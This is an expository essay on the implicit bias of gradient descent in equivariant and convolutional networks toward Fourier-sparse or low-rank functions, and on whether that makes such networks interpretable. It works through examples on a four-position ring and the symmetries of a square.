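# Does training equivariant neural networks by gradient descent produce simple, interpretable functions?

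## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A neural network is equivariant if its output changes in a fixed, known way when its input undergoes a transformation such as a shift, a rotation or a reordering. If the output does not change, the network is invariant. A classifier that gives a photograph the same label after a quarter turn is invariant to quarter turns. A program that outlines the cells in a microscope image is equivariant to quarter turns if the outlines turn with the image. Engineers usually obtain this behaviour through weight sharing, which means using the same trainable numbers at several places in the network. The best-known example is the ordinary convolutional network, which slides one small filter across every position of an image.

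The trainable numbers, or weights, normally start random. Gradient descent then measures the error on a set of training examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. A large network has a vast number of weight settings that fit the examples perfectly but disagree about other inputs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sees a safety problem here, because training ends at one of several algorithms that fit the data equally well, and nobody knows which. Two networks with equally low error can therefore behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. If training an equivariant network reliably ended at a function short enough to write down, one could read the function instead of guessing which algorithm the network had learned.

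Some theorems encourage that hope. For certain simplified equivariant networks, gradient descent provably moves toward functions made of few frequencies, or of few of the building blocks that replace frequencies for other symmetries. The questions here are where that simplicity comes from and whether it makes a trained network understandable.

Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks*, attribute the simplicity of the learned functions to the architecture and gradient descent acting together. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, argue that symmetry alone is enough, because under certain conditions the weights of an invariant network must be Fourier components, whatever procedure produced them. Chen and Zhu (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, suggest that tied weights add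 little that a network could not learn from data, since in their setting an unconstrained network reaches the same classifier once its training set includes the transformed copies of every example. A broader view is that neural networks learn simple functions anyway, in which case equivariance is not the reason for the simplicity. Whichever of these views is right, a short list of frequencies may not be enough to explain what a network computes.

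These positions come from separate literatures. Chen and Zhu replied to Lawrence and colleagues, but the authors were mostly not responding to one another, and their theorems concern different networks and different meanings of "simple". Comparing the theorems takes some mathematics, nearly all of which can be explained using four numbers arranged in a ring.

### Shifts of a ring and turns of a square

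Four numbers arranged on a ring, such as x = (4, 1, 0, 1), can be shifted around it. A shift by one place moves each number to the next position and the last number to the front, giving (1, 4, 1, 0). There are four shifts, by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places. Applying two in succession has the same effect as applying one of the four (3 places and then 2 is the same as 1), the shift by 0 changes nothing, and every shift can be undone by one of the four. A set of transformations with these properties is called a group. The four shifts form the cyclic group of order four, and composing them amounts to adding their numbers of places modulo 4. The order in which they are applied makes no difference, so the group is commutative.

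We write gx for the result of applying a transformation g to x. A function f is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x) for every g and every x, and invariant if f(gx) = f(x). (In general, g may act differently on outputs than on inputs, as long as the action is fixed in advance.) For example, replacing each number on the ring with the average of its two neighbours is equivariant. It turns (4, 1, 0, 1) into (1, 2, 1, 2) and the shifted input (1, 4, 1, 0) into (2, 1, 2, 1), which is the first output shifted by one place.

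Weight sharing follows from this condition. An arbitrary linear map from four numbers to four numbers has sixteen weights. If the map commutes with shifts, the weight connecting one position to another can depend only on the number of steps clockwise between them, which leaves four weights. These four weights are the filter, and applying it at every position is convolution. Neighbour-averaging has the filter (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). Equivariant functions remain equivariant when one feeds into the next, so engineers can build an equivariant network one layer at a time, as *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (2026) explains.

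Invariance is much more restrictive for linear functions. A linear function that ignores shifts has to give all four positions the same weight, so its output is always a multiple of their average. Lawrence and colleagues avoid this by letting the last layer of their linear networks have free weights. The earlier layers are equivariant, but the network as a whole is not invariant, and Chen and Zhu object to this.

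The symmetries of a square form a less obliging group. There are eight: four rotations, counting the one that does nothing, and four reflections. Follow the top-left corner through a clockwise quarter turn and then a left-right flip. The turn carries it to the top right and the flip brings it back to the top left. Flip first and turn second, and the same corner ends at the bottom right. Order matters, so the group is non-commutative. (Lawrence and colleagues write it D8, after its eight elements. Marchetti and colleagues index such groups by the number of corners, which would make it D4.)

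A group convolution network, or G-CNN, extends convolution to groups like this one. Its signals assign a number to each group element, so for the square a signal is a list of eight numbers. One can picture them as the responses of a fixed pattern-detector held against an image in each of its eight orientations. If g is such a signal and h a filter, the layer in Lawrence and colleagues' networks computes

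(g ⋆ h)(u) = Σᵥ g(uv) h(v),

where u and v run over the group and uv means their composition. Eight shared weights take the place of the sixty-four in an unconstrained layer.

### From positions to frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a signal on a ring as a mixture of waves. For a ring of D positions, with the scaling that Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, use, the coefficient at frequency d is

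x̂[d] = (1/√D) Σₚ x[p] e^(−2πi·pd/D).

With four positions the factor in front is 1/2, and the exponentials are just 1, −i, −1 and i. For x = (4, 1, 0, 1):

- x̂[0] = ½(4 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 3
- x̂[1] = ½(4 − i − 0 + i) = 2
- x̂[2] = ½(4 − 1 + 0 − 1) = 1
- x̂[3] = ½(4 + i − 0 − i) = 2

The transform of (4, 1, 0, 1) is (3, 2, 1, 2). Coefficient 0 measures the overall level, and coefficient 2 measures the pattern that alternates in sign from place to place. Coefficients 1 and 3 together describe a wave that goes round the ring once, and for real signals they are complex conjugates. The transform loses no information, and it preserves the sum of the squared entries, which is 18 for both lists.

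In these coordinates, a shift multiplies each coefficient by a complex number of size 1 and never mixes frequencies. For instance, the shifted signal (1, 4, 1, 0) has a coefficient of −2i where the original had 2.

Convolution over positions also becomes simpler, turning into multiplication at each frequency. For example, the neighbour-averaging filter (0, 1, 0, 1) has the transform (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying this entry by entry with (3, 2, 1, 2) gives (3, 0, −1, 0), which is the transform of the averaged signal (1, 2, 1, 2). (Strictly, these networks use cross-correlation, which multiplies by the complex conjugate of the filter's coefficient. The filter's coefficients are real here, so the result is the same.) When several convolutional layers follow one another, their coefficients at each frequency multiply, so a zero in any layer removes that frequency from the output of that layer and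 all later ones.

To do the same for the square, we replace frequencies with irreducible representations. A representation of a group assigns an invertible matrix to each element, so that composing two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible, or an irrep, if the only subspaces that every matrix maps to itself are zero and the whole space. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) describes irreps as the pieces that remain when a representation cannot be decomposed further. For a commutative group, every irrep over the complex numbers consists of 1×1 matrices, which are single numbers. The ring of four has four irreps, which are the four frequencies.

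Single numbers cannot fully represent the square's symmetries, because numbers commute and some of the symmetries do not. The square has four irreps of dimension 1, each of which assigns +1 or −1 to every symmetry, and one irrep of dimension 2, which assigns each symmetry the 2×2 matrix that rotates or reflects the plane accordingly. There are no others, because, as Levine notes, the squares of the dimensions always add up to the size of the group, and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 8.

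The group Fourier transform then gives one coefficient for each irrep ρ:

f̂(ρ) = Σᵤ f(u) ρ(u).

For an irrep of dimension 2, the coefficient is a 2×2 matrix. For example, one signal equals 1 on "do nothing" and on the left-right flip, and 0 on the other six symmetries. Its four one-dimensional coefficients are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Its matrix coefficient is the identity plus the matrix of the flip, and this sum has a 2 in one corner and zeros elsewhere. The sum has rank one, meaning that its outputs all lie on a single line, whereas the outputs of a full-rank 2×2 matrix fill the plane. A signal on a non-commutative group can therefore be sparse in two ways, because some coefficients can be zero and others can be nonzero matrices with less than full rank.

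Convolution now becomes matrix multiplication. Transforming the layer formula above gives a double sum of g(uv) h(v) ρ(u) over u and v. Let t = uv, so that u = tv⁻¹. Because ρ respects composition and its matrices here are unitary, ρ(u) = ρ(t) ρ(v)†, where † marks the conjugate transpose, which is the inverse of a unitary matrix. The sums over t and v then separate, leaving ĝ(ρ) ĥ(ρ)†. A product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors, so low rank in one layer carries through to the end of the stack, much as a zero does on the ring.

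### Where training ends up when many answers fit

The training error does not favor solutions with few frequencies or low rank. If gradient descent still finds such solutions, the cause is an implicit bias, which means that the training method favors some of the functions that fit the data over others without an explicit penalty. The standard example is linear classification.

Each training example is a list of numbers xₙ with a label yₙ of +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·xₙ, the sum of the entries weighted by w. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that at least one w gets every label right. The exponential loss, a common measure of error, adds up e^(−yₙ w·xₙ) over the examples. It is always positive, but scaling up a w that separates the data brings it as close to zero as we like. No finite w therefore minimizes the loss, and w grows without limit during training.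 Because doubling w doesn't change any prediction, the trained classifier's predictions depend only on the direction in which w grows.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified that direction. They proved that after t steps w equals ŵ·log t plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, where ŵ is the shortest vector satisfying yₙ ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example. This ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, meaning that its boundary separates the two classes and stays as far as possible from the nearest example. Gradient descent moves toward it because each step adds to w a weighted sum of the examples (with the sign of their labels), and the weights are the same exponentials that appear in the loss. An example with yₙ w·xₙ = 20 gets about 22,000 times less weight than one at 10. As w grows, only the examples nearest the boundary still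 have influence, and w becomes a combination of those alone, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution.

Two qualifications in the same paper matter for everything built on it. First, convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to the limiting direction typically falls like 1/log t, so halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A theorem about the limit may therefore be a poor description of a network trained for a reasonable number of steps. Second, the result is specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam, a popular alternative, have a different bias.

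Changing the training method can make the learned weights sparse, even with a single training example. Suppose that example is x = (3, 4), with label +1. The w with the smallest Euclidean length that satisfies w·x = 1 is (0.12, 0.16), which uses both inputs. If length is instead the sum of absolute values, the shortest w is (0, 0.25), which ignores the first input. Both classify the example correctly. Gradient descent leads to the Euclidean solution, while coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the sparse one.

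The way a function is parameterized can have the same kind of effect, even when the training method is fixed. Gunasekar and colleagues compared fully connected linear networks with linear convolutional networks whose filters are as wide as the input. Both can represent exactly the linear functions. Gradient descent takes the fully connected network to the maximum-margin solution and the convolutional one towards a solution with few frequencies.

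Researchers first pursued these results to explain generalisation (good performance on new data). Vardi (2022) argues in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that when inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions fit the data, and some of them generalise badly. But training ends at the direction with the largest margin, and standard bounds guarantee that large-margin predictors generalise well. These bounds have no bearing on whether a person can make sense of the resulting function.

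### "Simple" and "interpretable"

"Simple" has at least four meanings in this literature: few nonzero Fourier coefficients, low rank, low frequency, and a short description. Even on the ring of four, a signal can be simple in one sense and not in another. The signal (1, −1, 1, −1) has only one nonzero coefficient, but it is at the highest frequency. The spike (1, 0, 0, 0) is about as easy to describe as a signal can be, yet all four of its coefficients equal ½. This is an instance of the uncertainty principle, by which a signal cannot be concentrated in both position and frequency.

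On non-commutative groups, the number of nonzero entries means little because it depends on the coordinates chosen within each irrep. For example, a 2×2 matrix filled with ones has no zero entries, but a change of coordinates can turn it into a matrix with a single nonzero entry. The rank is one in both cases, so rank is the better measure. Low frequency has no obvious counterpart for the symmetry group of the square, because its five irreps have no natural order from slow to fast.

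The literature does not directly support treating these as one general tendency towards simplicity. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) lists biases towards low rank in deep architectures, towards sparsity in diagonal networks (which give each input its own chain of weights) and towards Fourier-sparsity in convolutional networks, citing separate work for each. Levine reports another meaning of simplicity from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning. In this theory, a solution is simpler if it has more near-optimal weight settings around it. The theory is exact for Bayesian learning, but whether it also predicts where gradient descent ends is an open question.

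Interpretability, unlike any of these, depends on whether people can understand the function. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that the term covers several distinct ideas and that even linear models are not inherently interpretable, because one with enough inputs is more than anyone can take in. Three tests are useful for trained equivariant networks, and a function can pass one and fail another.

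The most demanding test is whether a person can state the rule. This is close to Lipton's strictest sense of transparency, in which someone can contemplate the entire model at once and work through its calculations in reasonable time. Neighbour-averaging passes, since its rule is "average the two neighbours". Its spectrum, (1, 0, −1, 0), is sparse and exactly correct, but a reader who had only the spectrum would still need to do some work to find the rule.

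A weaker test is whether a person can predict the output on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this forward simulation. People receive an explanation and an input, and have to give the model's output, whether or not that output is right. The paper treats sparsity as a proxy for understanding, which researchers may rely on once experiments with people have confirmed it for the kind of model at hand. *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), defines a function as interpretable to a user if the two reach the same results from the same inputs. On this definition, interpretability comes in degrees and depends on the user. Checking every input is infeasible in general, since an image of ten by ten black-or-white pixels already has about 10³⁰ possible values. Linear functions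 are an exception, because their outputs on as many well-chosen inputs as there are positions determine them completely. Anyone who has the coefficients can predict every output, whether or not the coefficients are sparse. For a linear network, then, this test gives little reason to prefer sparsity, except that it reduces the arithmetic.

The remaining test is whether a person can predict the effect of changing a part. If the part belongs to the input, the test is a form of counterfactual simulation, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes as predicting behaviour on a perturbed input after seeing the original input, output and explanation. If the part lies inside the network, the test requires an intervention. Levine cautions that a quantity which predicts a feature may only be correlated with it, and that showing the network uses the quantity requires overwriting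 its internal value and checking whether the behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, distinguishes necessity from sufficiency. If the behaviour fails when a part is removed, that is evidence that the part was necessary. Evidence of sufficiency comes from copying in the part's value from another run and finding that the behaviour changes to match that run.

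A Fourier description of the whole function does not settle this last test. Suppose one network has two convolutional layers with coefficients 2 and 3 at some frequency, and another has layers with coefficients 1 and 6. Both networks compute a function with coefficient 6 at that frequency. But adding 1 to the first layer's coefficient increases the first network's output there by half and doubles the second network's.

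## Gradient descent favours few frequencies in linear convolutional networks

The best evidence that architecture and gradient descent together produce simple functions comes from networks without nonlinearities. Such a network computes a linear function however many layers it has, so its output on an input x is β·x for a single vector β, called the end-to-end predictor. Two linear networks with different architectures may be able to express exactly the same functions. If training then leads them to different functions, the reason cannot be a difference in what they can express.

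The fully connected and convolutional networks that Gunasekar and colleagues compared are such a pair. The convolutional one has L − 1 convolutional layers, each with a full-width kernel (a filter as long as the input), followed by a last layer with free weights, which makes L layers in all. The theorems describe where gradient descent takes β when the network has a single output, the data are separable and the loss is exponential:

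- The fully connected network ends at the maximum-margin solution, the β of smallest Euclidean length that satisfies yₙ β·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example. Depth makes no difference.
- The two-layer convolutional network ends at the β that satisfies the same constraints with the smallest sum of absolute Fourier coefficients, Σ|β̂[d]|.
- The convolutional network with L layers ends at a stationary point of (Σ|β̂[d]|^(2/L))^(L/2), again under the same constraints.

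The last expression is the 2/L norm of the Fourier coefficients. With more than two layers, it violates the triangle inequality, so it is not strictly a norm. At a stationary point, no small permitted change reduces the norm to first order, but the point need not be the minimum.

### From small weights to few frequencies

Gradient descent favours small weights, and the architecture determines which functions small weights can produce.

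Gunasekar and colleagues support the first half of this explanation with a theorem that covers both architectures. The direction in which the weights grow, once rescaled, satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of all squared weights subject to yₙ β·xₙ ≥ 1. This extends Soudry and colleagues' result from a single layer to any linear network in which doubling every weight multiplies β by a fixed power of two.

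Frequencies come in only with the second half, which asks how much squared weight an architecture needs to produce a given β. For two convolutional-type layers with weights w₁ and w₂, the calculation is short:

1. In Fourier coordinates the layers multiply, so β̂[d] = ŵ₁[d]·ŵ₂[d] at every frequency d. (Gunasekar and colleagues scale their convolutions by 1/√D so that no constant appears here.)
2. The Fourier transform preserves sums of squares, so the total squared weight is the sum over frequencies of |ŵ₁[d]|² + |ŵ₂[d]|².
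3. Each frequency can now be minimised separately. Let a and b be the sizes of the two layers' coefficients, so that ab = |β̂[d]|. Since (a − b)² is never negative, a² + b² is at least 2ab, with equality when a = b.
4. The cheapest way to produce β̂[d] therefore costs 2|β̂[d]|, and the cheapest way to produce all of β costs 2Σ|β̂[d]|.

With L layers, the same argument, using the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, gives a smallest total of L·Σ|β̂[d]|^(2/L). In a fully connected network, the smallest total is L‖β‖^(2/L), where ‖β‖ is the Euclidean length. At any depth, minimising this is the same as minimising ‖β‖, so the fully connected network favours no particular frequencies.

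Adding layers to the convolutional network increases the penalty for spreading weight over several frequencies. A single coefficient of size 1 gives Σ|β̂[d]|^(2/L) = 1 for any number of layers L. For two coefficients of size ½, the sum is 1 with two layers, 1.26 with three, 1.41 with four and 1.74 with ten. As L grows, the sum approaches the number of nonzero coefficients.

For a diagonal network, the same calculation yields few nonzero positions instead of few frequencies.

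### One training example

Suppose the training set is the single example x = (4, 1, 0, 1) with label +1. The Fourier transform of x is (3, 2, 1, 2), and each network's β must satisfy β·x ≥ 1.

The shortest such β points in the direction of x. Since x·x = 18, this β is x/18, and its transform, (3, 2, 1, 2)/18, uses all four frequencies. Training the fully connected network leads to this β.

The two-layer convolutional network instead minimises Σ|β̂[d]|. The transform preserves inner products, so for real coefficients β·x equals 3β̂[0] + 2β̂[1] + β̂[2] + 2β̂[3]. A coefficient of 1 adds the same amount to the sum at any frequency, but it adds 3 to the output at frequency 0 and only 2 or 1 elsewhere. The solution with the smallest sum therefore uses only frequency 0, which gives β̂ = (1/3, 0, 0, 0), or β = (1, 1, 1, 1)/6.

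The following table shows the least total squared weight with which each two-layer network can produce each solution.

| End-to-end predictor β | Frequencies used | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/18 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/6 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both functions output exactly 1 on x, but they differ on other inputs. On (−1, 1, 1, 1), the convolutional network's function outputs 1/3 and the fully connected network's outputs −1/9, so they predict opposite labels.

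The convolutional network classifies by the sign of the sum, which is an easy rule to state. Its output also stays the same when the input shifts, but only because frequency 0 is the strongest in this example. If the training input had been (1, −1, 1, −1), the network would have learned the alternating pattern, and its output would change sign when the input shifts by one place. This is possible because the last layer is free, which Chen and Zhu object to.

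### How quickly the other frequencies fade

The theorems describe the limit of training, but the example is simple enough that we can also follow it before the limit. At each frequency, gradient descent changes one layer's coefficient in proportion to the other layer's coefficient times the data's. The two layers therefore reinforce each other, and their coefficients grow exponentially at a rate set by the data. Gunasekar and colleagues prove their two-layer theorem by comparing these growth rates. They show that when the data makes the coefficient at one frequency grow faster than at another, the ratio of the larger to the smaller increases without bound.

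Suppose both layers start with the coefficient 0.1 at every frequency, and that the steps are infinitesimally small. The end-to-end predictor then has the transform

β̂ = 0.01 · (g³, g², g, g²),

where g starts at 1 and increases throughout training. The exponents are the data's own coefficients, 3, 2, 1 and 2. Relative to frequency 0, the coefficients at frequencies 1 and 3 have size 1/g.

The coefficients at frequencies 1 and 3 disappear very slowly. When the loss has fallen to one in a million, g is only about 7.3, and these coefficients are still 14% as large as the one at frequency 0. Halving that ratio requires a loss of about 10⁻⁴⁴. Smaller initial weights reduce it far more effectively than longer training. If the layers start at 0.001 instead of 0.1, the ratio is 0.6% at a loss of one in a million. How sparse a real network looks when training stops therefore depends heavily on how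 small its initial weights were, although the theorem about the limit does not cover this.

A third layer speeds up the process, because growth at each frequency now depends on the product of two other coefficients. When training starts from the same function, with 0.01 at every frequency and all layers equal, the figure is 3% at a loss of 10⁻⁶ and halves by the time the loss reaches about 10⁻¹⁴.

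But the third layer also makes the outcome depend on the starting point. Training now selects the frequency where the initial coefficient times the data's coefficient is largest. Suppose each layer starts with coefficients twice as large at frequencies 1 and 3 as at frequency 0. The product at frequencies 1 and 3 is then 4/3 of the product at frequency 0, so training selects frequencies 1 and 3. It ends at β = (1, 0, −1, 0)/4, which subtracts the third number from the first. This rule also gives x an output of 1, but it gives (−1, 1, 1, 1) the opposite label from the sum rule. With only two layers, training from the same starting point would take longer to select frequency 0 but would still do so.

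For networks with more than two layers, the first-order conditions for a stationary point fix the size of each nonzero coefficient but place no condition on the coefficients that are zero. In the example with three layers, every set of frequencies therefore has a stationary point that uses exactly those frequencies, provided 1 and 3 are kept or dropped together because β is real. One such point uses all four frequencies, with coefficients in the proportions 1/27, 1/8, 1 and 1/8. The theorem does not rule out this dense solution, since it is also a stationary point. But if the layers start out equal, training reaches it only when the products are exactly tied, so we should still expect sparse solutions.

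First-order conditions thus narrow down the possible functions but do not always determine a single one. Two training runs can both end at very sparse functions that follow different rules, which limits how well we can predict from these conditions which rule a network will learn.

### What the theorems assume

Gunasekar and colleagues assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights converge to a direction that separates the data with a positive margin. They also assume that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction, and that the phase of every Fourier coefficient converges, even for coefficients that vanish. Ideally, one would prove these assumptions. Given them, the result holds for almost all separable datasets and almost all initial weights, with sufficiently small steps.

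Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, removed some of these assumptions for infinitesimal steps. They prove that the loss goes to zero if, at every frequency, the last layer starts out smaller than each of the others by some margin. This condition can be checked before training, and it holds with probability 1 if the last layer starts at zero and the others are random. The assumption about the gradient's direction remains. Yun and colleagues claimed to have eliminated it in the conference version of the paper, but later corrected the error. For two layers and a single training example, they need no convergence assumptions at all, so the proof for the two-layer example above is complete for any initial weights that meet the condition.

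The choice of loss matters more. With squared error, where the network has to match a target number, the weights stay finite and the starting point has a lasting influence. Yun and colleagues analyse this case for full-width convolutional networks whose training inputs are mirror-symmetric, as x = (4, 1, 0, 1) is. Training minimises a weighted sum of the Fourier coefficients' magnitudes when the initial weights are very small, and a weighted sum of their squared magnitudes when the initial weights are very large. Suppose a two-layer network with equal initial sizes at every frequency has to output 1 on x. From a small start it ends near (1, 1, 1, 1)/6, which contains one frequency, and from a large start it ends near x/18, which contains four. Extra layers change the weighting in these sums but not the powers, so greater depth does not bring the stronger 2/L preference in this setting.

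### From frequencies to matrices

The ring covers only cyclic shifts. Lawrence and colleagues extended the classification results to every finite group.

The theorem of Yun and colleagues applies directly to commutative groups, such as the shifts of an image in two directions, because convolution is still multiplication at each frequency. Lawrence and colleagues' version of the result leaves out the assumption about the gradient's direction, which the correction by Yun and colleagues shows to be necessary for their proof. Lawrence and colleagues also describe the condition on the initial weights as likely to hold for random Gaussian weights. But if all L layers start with the same distribution, the last layer is the smallest at a given frequency with probability only 1/L, and the condition has to hold at every frequency. The result may still hold when the condition fails, because the condition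 is sufficient but has not been shown to be necessary.

For non-commutative groups, the layers combine by matrix multiplication, β̂(ρ) = ŵ_L(ρ)···ŵ₁(ρ) for each irrep ρ, and rank replaces the number of nonzero entries. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so a norm that favours low rank can be built from them. A 2×2 real matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and its singular values are the lengths of that ellipse's half-axes. Rotating the coordinates leaves these lengths unchanged.

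The p-Schatten norm of a matrix is the p-norm of its list of singular values. The quantity that takes the place of the 2/L norm is

( Σ_ρ d_ρ Σᵢ σᵢ(ρ)^(2/L) )^(L/2),

where d_ρ is the dimension of the irrep ρ and σᵢ(ρ) are the singular values of β̂(ρ). When every irrep has dimension 1, each coefficient has one singular value, its absolute value, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

The coefficient for the two-dimensional irrep of the square could be, for example, a 2×2 matrix of ones, with singular values 2 and 0, or √2 times the identity matrix, with singular values √2 and √2. The squared entries of each matrix add up to 4, but in a three-layer network the sum of σᵢ^(2/3) is 1.59 for the matrix of ones and 2.52 for the multiple of the identity. Training favours the matrix of ones because it has rank one, even though none of its entries are zero.

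The proof begins with the general theorem about small weights from Gunasekar and colleagues. Let z be the combination of training examples, multiplied by their labels, that the first-order conditions produce. It includes only the examples nearest the boundary. On the ring, the conditions require that at each frequency

ŵ_l = γ · ẑ · (the product of the other layers' coefficients, conjugated),

for some positive constant γ. Multiplying both sides by the conjugate of ŵ_l gives |ŵ_l|² = γẑβ̂*, where * marks the conjugate. The right-hand side is the same for every layer, so all layers have coefficients of equal size. Multiplying these equations together over all L layers and taking the L-th root gives |β̂|^(2/L) = γ|ẑ||β̂|. Either β̂ is zero at that frequency, or |β̂|^(2/L − 1) = γ|ẑ|, which is the stationarity condition for the 2/L norm.

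With matrices, the order of multiplication matters, so Lawrence and colleagues cannot simply multiply the equations together. They instead start from β̂β̂†, where † marks the conjugate transpose, and substitute the condition for one layer at a time from the inside out, which gives β̂β̂† = (γẑβ̂†)^L. They then calculate the generalised slopes of the Schatten norm at matrices of less than full rank, where it has no ordinary gradient, and show that a multiple of ẑ is one of them.

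This theorem needs stronger assumptions than the commutative one. It assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction, and that the weights converge in direction to a β that separates the data with a positive margin. For networks with two layers, it also assumes that no singular value of the rescaled ẑ exceeds 1.

On the ring, that last assumption corresponds to the requirement that the frequencies β keeps are those at which ẑ is largest. Without this requirement, the first-order conditions for the one-example network would allow β to consist of frequency 2 alone, the weakest in the data. Gunasekar and colleagues prove the requirement for the ring by comparing growth rates. Lawrence and colleagues assume it for non-commutative groups and expect that a more refined analysis would remove the assumption.

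The theorem also covers certain infinite groups, such as the rotations of a sphere, if the inputs and filters use only a fixed finite set of irreps. Practical networks for spherical images commonly have this limit, usually keeping only the low frequencies. Gradient descent can then favour only irreps that the engineer has kept.

### What the experiments measured

Lawrence and colleagues trained three three-layer linear networks on the same data: a G-CNN for the group in question, an ordinary convolutional network (a G-CNN for the cyclic group of the same size) and a fully connected network. All three fitted the training data perfectly. They plotted the Fourier Schatten norm of β during training, using the Fourier transform of the G-CNN's group for all three networks. They report the results only as curves, with 95% confidence intervals over 3 to 50 runs.

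The first group was the eight symmetries of the square, with inputs drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. The norm of the G-CNN fell towards the lowest value possible for any β that fits the data. The team estimated this value separately by solving a simplified version of the minimisation problem. The norms of the other two networks did not approach it. This is stronger support than the theorem gives, since a stationary point could have had a much higher norm.

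In the second experiment, the networks had to distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 5 from the MNIST image dataset. The group had 6,272 elements, combining all shifts of a 28-by-28 image with the eight symmetries of the square. The G-CNN again had the lowest norm of the three networks. It also had the lowest norm when the networks were trained on ten random inputs, using a group of 200 elements whose irreps include larger matrices.

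The most detailed results are for the dihedral group of order 60, the symmetries of a regular 30-sided polygon. This group has four irreps of dimension 1 and fourteen of dimension 2. After training, most of the G-CNN's Fourier coefficients were close to zero. The rest came in blocks of four, each containing the entries of one 2×2 matrix, and the values within a block were roughly equal. Lawrence and colleagues read this as a sign of low rank. The fully connected network showed no such pattern. The ordinary convolutional network showed a weaker version, possibly because the cyclic group's irreps resemble those of the dihedral group.

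Since the data were the same for all three networks, Lawrence and colleagues conclude that the sparsity comes from the architecture, not the task. The comparison supports that, but it does not show that the G-CNN's function is simpler in every sense, because they measured all three networks with the norm that theory predicts the G-CNN will reduce. Measured by Euclidean length, the fully connected network should have the simplest function, as it does in the one-example case.

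Lawrence and colleagues cite a theorem by Meshulam that extends the uncertainty principle to non-commutative groups. The number of group elements where a function is nonzero, multiplied by the sum of d_ρ times the rank of each coefficient, is at least the size of the group. For the polygon, a function with a single rank-one coefficient in a two-dimensional irrep must therefore be nonzero on at least 30 of the 60 elements. In the experiments, the trained G-CNN's β was indeed dense over the group elements.

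### Networks with nonlinearities

The theorems do not apply to nonlinear networks, because no single β describes such a network. Lawrence and colleagues instead computed the best linear approximation to the network around each training example, took the Fourier Schatten norm of each approximation and averaged the norms. They used these approximations only to measure the bias and warned against interpreting the network through them.

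They first added ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, between the layers of the networks for the 30-sided polygon. The G-CNN again had a lower average norm than the other architectures. So did a G-CNN trained to separate the MNIST digits 0 and 5. That G-CNN ended in a pooling layer that made the whole network invariant, whereas the linear theorems all rely on a last layer that breaks the symmetry.

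The most realistic test used a convolutional network for images on a sphere, trained on rotated digits. It departed from the theory in several other ways. The network had 20 channels (parallel filters) in one layer and 100 in the next, and the two layers kept different ranges of frequencies. Each training step used a random subset of the data. The loss was cross-entropy, the usual one for classification, because the network failed to learn with the exponential loss. The average norm was still lower than for a fully connected network and an ordinary convolutional one with the same fixed first layer.

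These results suggest that the preference persists in some form, but an average of local norms cannot show that the function as a whole is sparse. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and each piece could use a few frequencies that differ from those of other pieces. The average would look the same if every piece used the same few.

All of these measurements concern the training data. Lawrence and colleagues did not test whether sparser functions performed better on new inputs, and do not claim that they do in general. They note that one could construct tasks where the bias helps or hurts, depending on whether the true function has a small Fourier Schatten norm. A true function that depends on a single group element would be a bad match for the bias. They are somewhat optimistic about natural images on a sphere, because a few low frequencies often represent these images well.

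### Several classes and other open cases

A network that chooses among more than two classes needs several outputs, so its end-to-end predictor is a matrix with one row for each output. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that earlier results on recovering matrices imply that training a two-layer fully connected network with several outputs favours a predictor with a small sum of singular values, which tends to have low rank. They suspect that more layers strengthen this preference. The sharp contrast between convolutional networks, where training favours sparse predictors, and fully connected networks, where it does not, may therefore hold only for networks with a single output.

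Lawrence and colleagues leave open the cases of multiple classes, other losses, nonlinearities and smaller filters. Gunasekar and colleagues expect networks that combine parallel filters, pooling and nonlinearities to have a bias related to, but different from, sparsity in frequency. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), a study of diffusion models, mostly covers linear networks when it describes research on the bias of convolutional networks. It notes that exact solutions have proved hard to find even for two layers when the filters are narrower than the input.

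## Invariance alone can force weights to be Fourier components

Linear convolutional networks tend to use few frequencies because gradient descent tends towards small weights. Marchetti and colleagues derive Fourier components without assuming any training method, by starting from a network that is already invariant and working out what its weights must look like.

### One neuron on a ring

Consider a neuron with one complex weight for each of the four positions on the ring. It outputs |w·x|², the squared size of the weighted sum. Suppose its output is not always zero and never changes when the input shifts. A short argument then fixes the weights almost completely:

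1. Shifting the input by one place changes w·x in the same way as shifting the weights by one place in the other direction. Let w′ be the shifted weights, so that w′[p] = w[p+1]. Invariance means that |w′·x| = |w·x| for every x.
2. The two sums are therefore zero for exactly the same inputs. Two weight vectors with this property are multiples of each other, so w′ = cw for some complex number c.
3. Shifting the weights does not change their length, so c has size 1. In other words, c is a phase.
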